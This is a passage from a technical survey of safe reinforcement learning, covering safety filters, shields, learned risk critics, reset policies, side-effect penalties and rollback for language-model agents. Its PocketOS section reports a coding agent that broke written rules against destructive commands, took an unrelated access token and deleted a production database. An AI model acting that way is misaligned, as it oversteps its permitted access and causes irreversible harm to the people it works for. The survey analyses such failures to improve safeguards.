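SOOPER's first runs are only as safe as its prior policy. If that policy would exceed the budget, the switching rule does not help, because it can only replace a risky action with the prior policy's action. Wendl and colleagues tried three prior policies with different levels of caution, and SOOPER learned safely from all of them. But all three already met the budget, so the test did not cover cases where a team overestimates how safe its prior policy is.

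Uncertainty is calibrated if the true dynamics lie within the stated bounds with the stated probability. An ensemble cannot guarantee this because its networks can share an error, as can SPiDR's simulators. Yang and colleagues point out that a wrong model can still be safe if it overestimates danger. SOOPER also tolerated some errors in practice. It stayed within the budget when Wendl and colleagues added random disturbances that their theory does not cover, of up to 0.25 on actions ranging from −1 to 1.

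The uncertainty charge that the proof requires can be enormous. Wendl and colleagues set κ to

κ = C̄ · γ/(1 − γ) · (1 + √n) · β/w

where C̄ is the larger of the highest possible cost per step and a bound on the model's uncertainty, n is the number of state variables, and w is the standard deviation of the environment's noise. With C̄ at 1, γ at 0.99, n at 4, β at 2 and w at 0.1, κ is 5,940. An uncertainty of just 0.001 then adds about 6 to the cost of each step, which uses up a budget of 10 in two steps. The fallback would be in control almost all the time until the model became extremely accurate. A team that chooses a smaller κ gets more useful exploration, but it can no longer rely on the proof.

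Underestimating the smoothness constant L can lead to unsafe actions being certified as safe, while overestimating it can stop exploration. Between 0.4 and 0.5 metres per second, the cleaning robot's clearance falls by 22.5 centimetres for each metre per second of added speed. If the team used that rate as L, the first certificate would cover speeds up to 1.91 metres per second, at which the robot needs 91 centimetres to stop and has only 50 available. The team would not see the error in their data, which came from slow driving, where clearance changes least with speed.

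If L is too high, the safe set may hardly grow at all. For the accelerating point, Yang and colleagues obtained these results:

| Assumed smoothness constant | Share of the largest possible zone found |
|---|---|
| 1.73 (the true value) | 100% |
| 1.90 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 1.08% |
| 2.50 | 0.84% |

One suggestion is to start with an overestimate of the constant and lower it until the zone reaches a reasonable size, without going below the true value. It is hard to know when to stop, because the zone keeps growing even after the constant becomes unsafe. A physical bound is more trustworthy than a trend in the data. For the robot, the team can calculate one from its top speed and its weakest braking on a wet floor.

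Each reset renews the budget, so the permitted harm adds up over training. To keep a disaster like the robot's fall unlikely, the team would need a tiny budget per run, and the model would have to predict harm precisely enough to stay within it. Wendl and colleagues name limits on the probability of entering particular states as an open problem, along with learning from a single run without resets.

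When its assumptions hold, SafeMDP avoids every unsafe state and always keeps a way back. Despite its age, it is the better starting point for a team with one robot and a reliable model of how that robot moves. If the robot sometimes slips, the model is no longer exact and the proof no longer applies.

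## Checking each action before it is carried out

SOOPER's switching rule checks each action that the new policy proposes before the real system carries it out. A component that does this is called a safety filter, or shield. If an action fails the check, the system carries out a safer one instead. Kushwaha and colleagues note that teams often use filters to enforce limits at every step, because such limits are hard to learn. A later section covers reviewers of a language model's tool calls, which do similar work.

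### A cart and an edge

A cart moves towards the edge of a platform at its full speed of 2 metres per second. It can brake at 2 metres per second squared, so it needs 1 metre to stop (v²/2a). Its policy chooses an action every 0.1 seconds, during which the cart travels 0.2 metres at full speed.

Suppose the policy proposes to keep that speed. With 1.3 metres left, the cart would have 1.1 metres at the next decision, which is still enough to stop, so the filter lets the action through. With 1.1 metres left, the cart would have only 0.9 metres at the next decision, which is too short to stop in. The filter therefore brakes now, and the cart stops 10 centimetres from the edge.

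The filter has to keep the cart inside the safe set, which here is every combination of distance and speed from which full braking can still stop it in time. If the filter checked only the next position, the cart could keep its speed until less than 0.2 metres remained, which is far too late to brake. Shields, control barrier functions and predictive filters all keep the system inside a safe set, but they find that set in different ways.

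### Shields built from a formal model

In its narrower sense, a shield is a filter derived from a model small enough for a computer to check exhaustively. Pranger and Könighofer (2026) build one in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*.

1. Write the environment as an MDP, keeping only the features that matter for safety. For the cart these are distance and speed, not the cargo.
2. State the limit in temporal logic, a notation for claims about what happens over time, such as "the cart never goes over the edge". Choose the largest acceptable risk, δ.
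3. Before training, compute the risk of every action in every state with a model checker, a program that calculates how likely a model is to break such a claim.
4. During training, match each observation to a state of the model and allow only actions whose risk is at most δ.

The risk of an action is

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · p(s′), summed over next states s′

where P is the transition probability and p(s′) is the lowest chance of an eventual violation that any policy can achieve from s′.

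Suppose the cart's brake responds one step late in 1 per cent of stops. At full speed, the risks are then:

| Distance left | Risk of keeping speed | Risk of braking |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 m | 1% | 0 |
| 1.1 m | 100% | 1% |

At 1.3 metres, the cart may keep its speed if δ is 1 per cent but must brake if δ is 0.1 per cent. If it still reaches 1.1 metres at full speed, neither action meets the stricter threshold, so the shield allows braking, the less risky of the two. The threshold applies to each decision separately, so small risks still add up over training.

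A shield can remove unsafe actions before the agent chooses, which requires a learning algorithm that accepts such restrictions. It can also replace an unsafe action after the agent chooses it. Replacing actions works with any learning algorithm, but Pranger and Könighofer warn that it may bias what the agent learns.

In one test, a simulated agent had to cross slippery tiles without sliding into lava. With δ at 1 or 0.1 per cent, shielded agents had few accidents and earned high rewards early. An agent without a shield also learned to earn a reasonable reward, but it kept sliding into the lava throughout training. In another test, an adversary could catch the agent. The shield was designed for an adversary that always makes the worst possible move for the agent. With the shield, the agent soon learned to reach the goal and avoid capture. Without it, the agent never learned to avoid the adversary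 effectively. The tool that computes these shields lists every state explicitly, so it suits only small problems.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function, h, gives every state a number that is zero or more inside the safe set and negative outside it. The filter allows an action only if

∇h(s) · ( m(s) + b(s)·a ) ≥ −α( h(s) )

The left side is the rate at which h changes. It combines m(s), how the state changes by itself, with b(s)·a, the effect of the action. On the right, α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The margin h can therefore shrink, but only more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so it never becomes negative.

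For the cart, h is the distance left minus the stopping distance, d − v²/4. Let α(h) be κh, where κ sets how fast the margin may shrink, and let the action u be the braking rate. At 2 metres per second the inequality becomes

u ≥ 2 − κh

With κ at 5 per second, the cart must brake at 0.5 metres per second squared or more when 1.3 metres remain, and at 1.5 or more when 1.1 metres remain. If the policy proposes 0.2 at 1.3 metres, the filter raises it to 0.5, the nearest allowed value, but if the policy proposes 1, the filter leaves it unchanged. The cart slows gradually instead of braking fully at the last moment.

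The inequality assumes continuous control, so a filter that acts only every 0.1 seconds can fail if κ is too large. With κ at 20, the filter would not require braking at 1.1 metres, and 0.1 seconds later the cart could no longer stop in time.

Finding the nearest allowed action is fast if the action enters the dynamics linearly, as it does here. Finding h is harder, especially with moving obstacles. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis can compute the largest safe set, but Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call it infeasible beyond four state dimensions. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) instead learns a barrier function from trajectories along the boundary of the safe set, and uses it as a filter for human-driven vehicles at their handling limits.

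### Predictive filters

A predictive filter uses a model to check each action, so it does not need an explicit description of the safe set. At every step, it searches for a complete plan that starts with the proposed action, breaks no limit, and ends somewhere a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. If no such plan exists, the filter looks for the action closest to the proposed one that does have such a plan. Krasowski and colleagues explain that if this search also fails, the system continues with the plan from the previous step.

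When the cart is 1.3 metres from the edge, it can continue at full speed for one step and then brake for ten, stopping 10 centimetres from the edge. At 1.1 metres, no plan that starts by keeping that speed can stop the cart before the edge. The cart can still follow the rest of the earlier plan, which starts with braking.

The plan must end with the cart at rest, because otherwise the filter could accept a plan after which a fall is certain. Suppose the filter looked only five steps ahead and did not require a stop. At 1.1 metres it would accept one step at full speed followed by four of braking, since the cart would still be on the platform with 0.26 metres left. But the cart would be moving at 1.2 metres per second and would need 0.36 metres to stop, so it would fall.

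### Learned filters

When a team has no usable model, it can train a safety critic, a network that estimates the chance of a later violation after action a in state s:

Q_risk(s, a) = c(s) + (1 − c(s)) · γ · E[ Q_risk(s′, a′) ]

Here c(s) is 1 if state s breaks a limit and 0 otherwise, and a′ is the next action. The filter rejects any action whose estimate is above a threshold. The threshold has to be low because discounting shrinks the estimate when the harm would come later.

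*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) combines such a critic with a task policy, which pursues reward, and a recovery policy, which takes over when the critic's estimate is too high. Before training on the task, the critic and the recovery policy learned from stored examples of violations, many of them deliberate. In one simulated task, 1,000 recorded steps were enough for good results.

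Thananjeyan and colleagues measured the ratio of task successes to violations. Their method's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in six simulated tasks, and 3 times as high in three runs on a physical surgical robot. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when violations occurred. The critic had therefore detected the danger, but either it did so too late or the recovery policy could not escape the danger.

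*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, by Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), deliberately makes the critic overestimate danger. Training raises the estimates for actions that the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions in the stored data. The agent draws up to 100 candidate actions and takes the one with the lowest estimate, even if none is below the threshold. In simulation, this cut failures by up to 50 per cent compared with earlier methods. The agent still failed quite a few times when the tolerated failure probability was zero, because an untrained critic has to learn from some failures.

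Filters have since become much more reliable. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained a critic and a fallback policy in a simulator and then used them in two filters. One relied on the critic's estimate. The other simulated the proposed action followed by the fallback policy, and accepted the action only if the simulated car stopped safely. On two driving tasks with five random seeds each, the filter that simulated the stop allowed no violations while the task policy trained. The critic-based filter allowed some, though fewer than occurred with CPO or a standard algorithm. Both filtered agents matched or exceeded the final reward of the other methods. A team that can simulate a stop accurately should do so rather than rely on the critic alone.

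Oh and colleagues also prove that a perfect filter does not reduce long-run reward. A perfect filter changes only actions that could take the system out of the largest possible safe set. It makes every policy safe and leaves safe policies unchanged, so the best filtered policy gets the same reward as the best safe policy. A filter with a smaller safe set lacks this guarantee because it may block actions that the best safe policy would take.

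Several projects in 2026 tried to get closer to that ideal:

- *FAITH* (2026) learns a filter for systems with many state variables. It performed almost as well as a filter derived analytically, and a standard algorithm that trained through the finished filter achieved 100 per cent safety. Cutting the maximum penalty for harm to a quarter made the filter less safe.
- *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) starts with a known safe set and recomputes it as data arrive. The new set replaces the old one only if it passes a certification test.
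- *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains the filter in a learned model before the agent starts on the task. Training concentrates on states close to failure that the filter can still correct, with extra weight on those that promise high reward, where an overcautious filter would do the most damage to later learning.
- *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains the filter itself by reinforcement learning, with a fixed penalty for a violation and another that grows with the square of the change to the proposed action. If those were the only terms, a violation penalty of 10 and a weight of 1 on changes would make a violation cheaper than a correction of 4 units, so a filter of this kind needs separate verification.

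### What the learner should record

When the filter replaces an action, the team must decide which action the learner should record and with what reward. Suppose that at 1.1 metres the cart proposes to keep its speed, and the filter brakes instead.

| What the learner records | What it can learn |
|---|---|
| Proposed action, actual result | Keeping speed here leads to a safe stop |
| Executed action, actual result | Braking here leads to a safe stop, but nothing about keeping speed |
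| Proposed action, actual result, penalty | Keeping speed here is worse than braking |
| Proposed action, penalty, end of episode | Keeping speed here ends all further reward |

Recording only the executed action can keep the agent from making progress. Thananjeyan and colleagues found that their task policy rarely succeeded when it learned this way, because it never learned to associate the actions it proposed with what happened next. Recording the proposed action solved the problem.

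Krasowski and colleagues compared four options for what to record on a simulated quadrotor: the proposed action with a penalty, the proposed action without one, the executed action, or both actions. They averaged the results over five learning algorithms with ten seeds each. Recording the proposed action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, and beat the average of the unfiltered algorithms. Recording the executed action helped only when the filter substituted the nearest safe action, and hurt when it substituted a random safe one.

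Without a penalty, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned more reward on average than replacing them with the nearest safe ones. One possible reason is that the nearest safe action always lies on the boundary of what is allowed, so the agent explores that boundary too much and the rest too little.

### SAILR and life without the filter

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, designed SAILR to produce a policy that is safe after the team removes the filter. SAILR compares the proposed action a with the action of a backup policy μ, and intervenes if

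Q(s, a) − Q(s, μ) > η

where Q estimates the chance of a later violation if the backup policy takes over afterwards. The backup policy then keeps the real machine safe. The learner's record ends at the intervention, with the proposed action and a reward of −1, as if the episode had stopped there.

Because the rule compares two risks, it does not intervene when the backup policy is no safer than the agent. With 0.9 metres left at full speed, the cart will fall whether it brakes or not, so SAILR lets the agent choose. That makes sense if every fall is equally bad, but braking would reduce the speed of impact, and a yes-or-no measure of harm ignores that benefit.

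Wagener and colleagues prove that, without the filter, the learned policy's discounted chance of a violation is at most

(chance with the filter) + ε / penalty

where ε is how far the policy falls short of the best total reward in the altered problem. This bound is weaker than it looks. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards of up to 1 per step, the total can reach 100. A policy that falls short by just 1 has an ε of 1, so with a penalty of 1 the bound allows certain failure. A penalty of 100 would reduce the extra term to 1 per cent, provided that training still came equally close to the best total. The bound on lost reward would roughly double, from 101 to 200 times the chance that the best policy triggers the filter.

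The guarantee also requires the filter to leave at least one action available wherever it blocks others. Suppose a filter took over whenever the cart came within half a metre of the edge, whatever action the agent proposed. Every action there would bring the same penalty, so the agent could not learn which was safe. If it could earn enough reward on the way, it would go there despite the penalty.

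In one experiment, a simulated running robot had to keep part of its body within a range of heights. A simple filter decided whether to intervene based on the predicted height after the next action. There were no violations during training, but the policy was consistently unsafe once the filter was removed. Policies trained with filters that planned several steps ahead remained safe without them. A lack of violations during training therefore doesn't show that a policy will be safe without its filter.

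### How an agent comes to depend on its filter

If the learner records the proposed action without a penalty, the cart can learn to drive at full speed and leave the braking to the filter. This may be the fastest safe way to reach the edge, and Oh and colleagues' theorem permits it as long as the same filter stays in place. But the policy itself never learns to brake. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) stresses that the guarantee holds for the filtered action but not for the policy alone.

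If the filter is added only after training, the policy may keep proposing actions that the filter rejects. The machine then alternates between the policy's actions and the filter's replacements, an effect known as chattering. Training through the filter reduces chattering. In the *FAITH* experiments, reward fell and safety became slightly worse without it. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also uses the same filter in training and deployment, so that the robot learns task strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides.

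In most cases it is best to penalise interventions during training and keep the filter afterwards. The penalty encourages the policy to brake without the filter's help, and the filter still catches its mistakes. To measure how much the policy depends on the filter, the team can run it in a simulator with the filter switched off and count the violations. The team should also plot how often the filter intervenes, because a rate that stays high late in training suggests that the agent still relies on the filter for part of the task. SAILR is most useful when the team cannot keep the filter after training, for example because the filter's planning needs a computer that the finished robot will not carry.

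### How filters fail

A filter with a wrong model can approve a fatal action. If the cart's worn brakes deliver only 1.5 metres per second squared, it needs 1.33 metres to stop. The filter still allows full speed at 1.3 metres from the edge and brakes at 1.1, so the cart goes over. The error shows up as a gap between predicted and measured motion. After one step of braking, the speed should be 1.8 metres per second but is 1.85. By then it is too late to stop, so the team should test the brakes well away from the edge and set the filter's model to the weakest braking the cart might have. Krasowski and colleagues state the general condition that a guarantee holds only if the model covers everything the real system might do.

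Sometimes the filter has no safe action available, perhaps because a gust has pushed the machine out of the safe set or an episode started outside it. The filter then has to choose the least bad action or follow an old plan that may no longer work. The team should log each such case and investigate it like an accident, even if no harm followed. If the system was supposed to stay in the safe set, a single case shows that an assumption was wrong.

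Excess caution is easier to overlook, because nothing breaks. A filter that assumed braking of only 0.5 metres per second squared would make the cart start braking about 4 metres from the edge, although 1 metre is enough. The cart could come closer only at lower speeds, so the agent would never learn a task that needs full speed there. Typical signs of an overcautious filter are low reward, many interventions and an agent that hardly moves. The team can replay rejected actions in a trusted simulator to see how many were safe. But a filter that intervenes less often is not necessarily better. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that most filters that correct an agent's chosen actions intervene only when the agent is about to do something unsafe, and may then force it onto a safe but poor course.

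The most serious gap is a hazard the filter cannot observe. If a person steps in front of the cart, a filter that tracks only the distance to the edge will approve every action up to the collision. *Robust Predictive Output-Feedback Safety Filter for Uncertain Nonlinear Control Systems* (2022) notes that predictive filters typically need to know the full state and do not handle partial measurements. Even a sensor that covers the hazard may report it late, as the section on handover discusses. The filter's log gives no warning of these hazards because it shows only approved actions. The team needs a separate record of accidents and near misses, and should look for any that happened without the filter intervening first.

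## Resets, reversible actions and undo

When a filter lets a harmful action through, the damage depends on whether anyone can reverse it. If a robot pushes a block off its table, someone can put it back in a few seconds, but if it breaks a wine glass, the damage is permanent. A team can train the agent to avoid states it can't return from, or build undo into the systems it acts on.

### Learning to go home

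After each episode with a physical robot, a person often returns everything to the starting state, and learning stops until this is done. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained two policies that take turns. The forward policy attempts the task, and the reset policy earns its own reward for bringing everything back to the start.

Before each forward action, the reset policy's critic estimates Q_reset(s, a), the total reset reward to expect after action a in state s. The agent may take the action only if

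Q_reset(s, a) > Q_min

In Eysenbach and colleagues' method, a reset policy takes over when the agent proposes an action whose Q_reset value is below a threshold, Q_min. They call this an early abort. If the reset reward is 1 for a successful return and 0 otherwise, Q_reset is the probability of getting back, so with Q_min at 0.4 the agent would refuse a move that left it a 30 per cent chance. Moldovan and Abbeel's return condition has the same purpose, but Eysenbach and colleagues' agent learns its chance of return from experience instead of computing it from a map. If the reset policy fails several times in a row, the agent counts as stuck and a person has to step in, which is called a hard reset.

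All the experiments ran in simulation. In a gridworld with traps, raising Q_min from 0 to 0.4 cut hard resets by 78 per cent without increasing the number of steps needed to solve the task. When an arm had to push a puck, the method learned somewhat more slowly than standard training, which resets after every episode, but reached the same reward with half as many hard resets. When a robot had to run on a cliff, the method needed about a tenth as many hard resets as standard training and ended with a higher reward, probably because the robot spent less time stuck after falls.

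A reset policy was useful even in a task where nothing could go wrong, swinging a ball into a cup. An agent without one failed to learn the task because, once the ball was in, it could collect the maximum reward by holding it there and never practised the catch again.

The method's weak point is its critic. A version with a single critic failed to learn the puck task and still needed many hard resets, so most experiments used 20 critics. More critics do not help with unfamiliar dangers, and Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the agent can learn to avoid a dangerous state only after it has visited that state, or a similar one, and needed a hard reset. The method also treats all hard resets as equally bad, and a real robot would have to judge from noisy sensors whether it had restored the starting state.

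Later methods dealt with some of this. Thananjeyan and colleagues trained a recovery policy that learns about danger from stored violations before the task begins and only has to reach safety, not the starting state. Sharma, Gupta and colleagues continued the effort to train robots with few resets in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning via Subgoal Curricula*. They say resets still take a lot of human supervision and equipment.

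An agent can also estimate reversibility without trying to go back. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) lists a 2021 method by Grinsztajn and colleagues that learns which of two observations tends to come first. If a vase is always whole before it is in pieces, the change is probably irreversible. A robot that moves back and forth between Dock and Hall produces both orders about equally often, so that move looks reversible. The estimate can mislead if the data are one-sided. If every recorded run starts at the Dock and ends in the Hall, this reversible move looks irreversible.

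### Penalties for side effects

An agent can return to its starting position and still have caused damage along the way, as when a robot breaks a vase before returning to its dock. Side-effect penalties are meant to discourage such damage without requiring designers to list every fragile object.

Relative reachability, the measure in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), counts the states that the agent's action has put out of reach:

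penalty = (1/N) · Σ max( R(s′, x) − R(s, x), 0 ), summed over all N states x

Here s is the state after the action and s′ is the baseline, the state that would otherwise have occurred. In the simplest version, R(s, x) is 1 if some policy can get from s to x and 0 if not. The agent maximises reward minus β times the penalty.

A robot moves through a room of six cells in two rows, A B C above D E F, with a vase on B. It starts at A, has to reach C and loses 1 point for each move. Going straight across takes two moves and breaks the vase, while going round through D, E and F takes four. There are 11 possible states, five with the vase whole, since the robot cannot stand on B without breaking it, and six with it broken. The robot can reach all 11 from the start but only six after stepping onto B, so the penalty for that step is the fraction of states it can no longer reach, 5/11 or about 0.45.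 The other moves carry no penalty because the robot can reverse them. If the penalty is weighted by β, the robot loses 2 + 0.45β points by going straight and 4 by going round, so it goes round if β is above 4.4.

Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced, measures lost or gained ability instead of lost states. The designer picks some auxiliary reward functions, which the agent does not pursue, and the agent estimates how well it could pursue each one:

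penalty(s, a) = Σ | Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅) | / Σ Q_i(s, ∅), summed over the auxiliary rewards i

where ∅ means doing nothing for one step. Suppose one auxiliary reward pays 1 for every step that ends with the vase whole, another pays 1 for every step that ends in A, and the discount factor is 0.9. Doing nothing at A is worth 10 on each. Stepping onto B reduces the first to 0 and the second to 9, a penalty of 11/20 = 0.55. Stepping down to D leaves the first at 10 and reduces the second to 9, a penalty of 0.05.

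With only the second auxiliary reward, both steps would have a penalty of 0.1, so the penalty would not protect the vase. The choice of auxiliary rewards also affects how gains are penalized, because the formula counts absolute differences. A reward for standing in C would add to the penalty for stepping onto B, even though that step brings the agent closer to C. Gains are penalized deliberately, because an agent that greatly increases its own power can be as worrying as one that breaks things.

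### What the agent's effects are measured against

Both penalties need a baseline, and each obvious choice gives the agent some bad incentive.

| Baseline | Bad incentive |
|---|---|
| The state at the start | Interference: the robot stops a person from eating the last biscuit, because nobody can uneat it |
| The state if the agent had never acted | Offsetting: the robot earns a reward for catching a falling vase, then smashes it, because without the robot it would have broken |
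| The state if the agent did nothing on this step | Free harm: a car on a bend would crash if it did nothing, so the penalty for steering into a fence may be zero |

The 2018 paper adopted the stepwise baseline in the last row because it removes the incentives in the first two examples. For the car, the paper suggests a better default, such as following the road, but notes that such a default is hard to define for every task. A stepwise comparison also misses delayed harm unless the team simulates what happens next. For example, when a robot opens a window, the comparison does not count the vase that the wind is about to knock over.

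Doing nothing never has a penalty under a stepwise baseline, so if furniture blocked the way round, a robot with a large β would stay at A forever. That may be right for a Ming vase but not for a paper cup, and the basic formula does not distinguish between them. The 2018 paper proposes giving each state its own weight, which means designers must again do some of the work of listing what matters.

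These penalties are also hard to scale. The experiments computed reachability between all pairs of states and used a simulator to find the baseline. A room with 20 objects that can each be whole or broken has about a million possible states, or about a trillion pairs, without counting the robot's position. The penalties are worth trying in a small simulated task, but a team with a real machine would do better to list its fragile objects and penalize the machine for breaking them.

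### Four classes of software action

Software agents have an advantage over robots, because computers can store exact copies of files and databases. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort the actions of language-model agents by what it takes to reverse them:

| Class | What can follow | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Nothing needs undoing | Querying a database |
| Exactly reversible | An inverse action restores the earlier state | Creating a file, then deleting it |
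| Compensable | A further action leaves an acceptable state, at some cost | Cancelling a ticket for a fee |
| Irreversible | No remedy, or only one at a prohibitive cost | Deleting the only copy of some data |

Zhai and colleagues argue that a better model cannot remove the costs in the last two rows. Once an email has been sent, for example, planning cannot undo it. It does help to change the tools, for instance by adding a cancellation function or moving the irreversible steps to the end.

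Whether an action can be undone often depends on the circumstances as well as the action. Deleting a file, for example, is reversible only if someone saved its contents first. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration: someone recorded the earlier state in full, the person or agent responsible can restore it without help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

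Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to software. They labelled 333 as read-only, only 31 as exactly restorable and 115 as belonging to the most severe class. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 that included all 31, and approved the exactly restorable label for just two tools. Most of these second ratings were suggestions from an AI system that Sufi accepted in batches, so they are not an independent check. They still show how easily a tool that looks reversible can fail a closer review.

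A team can use such ratings to block actions before the agent takes them, though this can interfere with the task. Kang and colleagues built a gate that searches for a sequence of actions that would undo the proposed one, scores the sequence by its weakest step and blocks the proposed action if the score is below 0.8. In simulated customer service, the gate raised average reward in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and task. For the strongest model, reward fell from 0.66 to 0.54 on airline tasks, where some legitimate requests have no good inverse. Kang and colleagues point out that reward does not measure prevented harm, so the experiment shows the gate's drawbacks better than its benefits. Asking a person before taking irreversible actions is less rigid, and the next section covers that approach.

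### Snapshots, compensation and delay

A snapshot is a stored copy of the state at one moment. It has to exist before the mistake, and it should be out of reach of whatever destroys the original. Restoring a snapshot can also erase later work. If an agent edits a file at noon, a colleague adds a paragraph at one o'clock and someone restores the eleven o'clock copy at two, the paragraph is gone. Waghmare and Sufi confirmed this in tests with files and databases. It is safer to restore the copy only if nothing has changed since the agent's edit, or to merge the two versions and ask for help where they overlap. According to the documentation of the hosting company Railway, restoring one of its database backups removes any newer backups. Railway also offers point-in-time recovery, which can return a database to any moment in a stored period.

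Compensating actions come from database research of the 1980s. In a design called a saga, each step of a long job has a remedy prepared in advance. If a hotel booking fails after the flight and car have been booked, the system cancels the car and then the flight. It works backward because a later step may depend on an earlier one. Zhai and colleagues apply the idea when a user changes the request halfway through. Their algorithm finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request and redoes the work only from there. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, it matched the quality of starting over while discarding about one-fifteenth as many completed steps. However, the algorithm as printed applies the remedies from earliest to latest, so a team that copies it would need to reverse the order.

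With delayed commitment, the system accepts the agent's request but carries it out later, so anyone with the right access can cancel it before there is anything to undo. An email can wait in an outbox for ten minutes, and a deleted database can stay on disk for two days. The delay helps only if the agent cannot skip it and someone notices the mistake in time.

### AgentRewind and the rarity of rollback

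Few agent systems offer resets, reversible actions or undo. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks. Only 27 offered a way to roll back decisions based on that information, and none reported how often recovery succeeded after corruption or what resources it required. The count is an estimate, but Ding and colleagues searched specifically for work on rollback, so a poorly targeted search is unlikely to explain the low number.

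*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) supplies some of the missing figures. Each time the language model makes a decision, the system stores a checkpoint of the agent's context (the text the model works from) and the files in its workspace. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint and writes a note on what it has learned. The system restores the context and files from that checkpoint, adds the note to the context and lets the agent try again.

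In one task, an agent had to repair a software library and catalogue some images, including six deliberately damaged files that had to stay unchanged. It chose a wrong setting, and the catalogue program overwrote all six. An agent that could only continue from that point made new damaged files that did not match the originals. An agent that started over after each failure got the files back but lost its repairs, and it failed 26 restarts in a row. With AgentRewind, the agent went back to just before the catalogue step, kept its repairs and finished the task.

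The main tests used 82 engineering tasks. With the model GPT-5.4, the results were:

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Without restoring the files | 43.9% |
| Without restoring the context | 65.9% |
| Without the note | 51.2% |

Two of the partial versions did worse than no rewinding. Rewinding an agent's context but not its files leaves it with false information about its workspace. Without the note, the agent is liable to repeat the mistake.

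After each submission, the agents also had help that they would often lack in practice, from an automatic checker that described the first requirement their work did not meet. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs from other systems and found that in 72 per cent, evidence against the error had appeared before the failure. In 88 per cent of those runs, no agent acted on it. The errors typically entered about a fifth of the way through, so a checkpoint from shortly before the failure would already have contained them. Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. A language model annotated the runs, so these figures are approximate.

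*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) adds a separate reviewer, also a language model, so that the decision to roll back is not left to the language-model agent alone. The reviewer inspects the run at intervals, and more often when the run looks doubtful. If it decides to roll back, the system looks for the latest checkpoint that does not contain the cause of the failure. The agent keeps a record of what it saw on the abandoned path, but must check that information again before using it. For example, a key it took from a drawer will be back in the drawer. The method raised average success by up to 6.57 percentage points over the alternatives tested.

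AgentRewind restores only files in the workspace. It cannot reverse a network request or a change in someone else's system.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, the AI coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was working in a staging environment, a copy for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and sent a single delete request to Railway, which hosted the data. The volume held the production database, and deleting the volume also removed the backups that PocketOS could see. The deletion took nine seconds, and Euronews' *An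 AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reports that the outage lasted more than 30 hours.

PocketOS went back to a three-month-old copy. Customers arrived to collect rental cars, but the system had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the Saturday helping rental firms rebuild them. On 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered the data, "apparently in full" according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the customer has all its data back.

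| Safeguard | How it did |
|---|---|
| Written rules against destructive commands | The agent had them and broke them |
| A token limited to its purpose | Missing: a token meant for managing web domains could delete volumes |
| Backups under the customer's control | The newest one within reach was three months old |
| Railway's offsite disaster backups | Available, but only Railway could use them |
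| Rewinding the agent's workspace | No use: the data lay on another company's servers |
| Compensating actions | Partial: staff rebuilt bookings from payments, calendars and emails |
| Delayed deletion | Missing on the route that the agent used |

Delaying the deletion would have been the simplest effective safeguard. Railway's dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but its API deleted them immediately. Crane alerted the company within ten minutes, so even an hour's delay would have been enough. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to all deletions and also delays the deletion of backups. The agent's token also gave it far more access than its task required. Crane says that Railway offered no way to limit a token, while Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but that the process of creating one did not make the choice clear.

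Despite the recovery, the deletion was not a reversible action. It fails Waghmare and Sufi's second condition because PocketOS could not restore the data without Railway's help. PocketOS also could not count on that help. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer asks about a volume deleted on 13 April, and an employee replies that deletion through this interface is immediate and permanent. A team should rate an action's reversibility by the recovery it has tested itself, not by what a supplier may manage in an emergency.

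### What a restore cannot bring back

Recipients who have read a message still know what it said after the mailbox is restored. The sender can write a correction, but it cannot make a disclosed password or patient's diagnosis secret again. Waghmare and Sufi therefore put any intended disclosure to outsiders in their most severe class, even if the sender can delete the stored copy.

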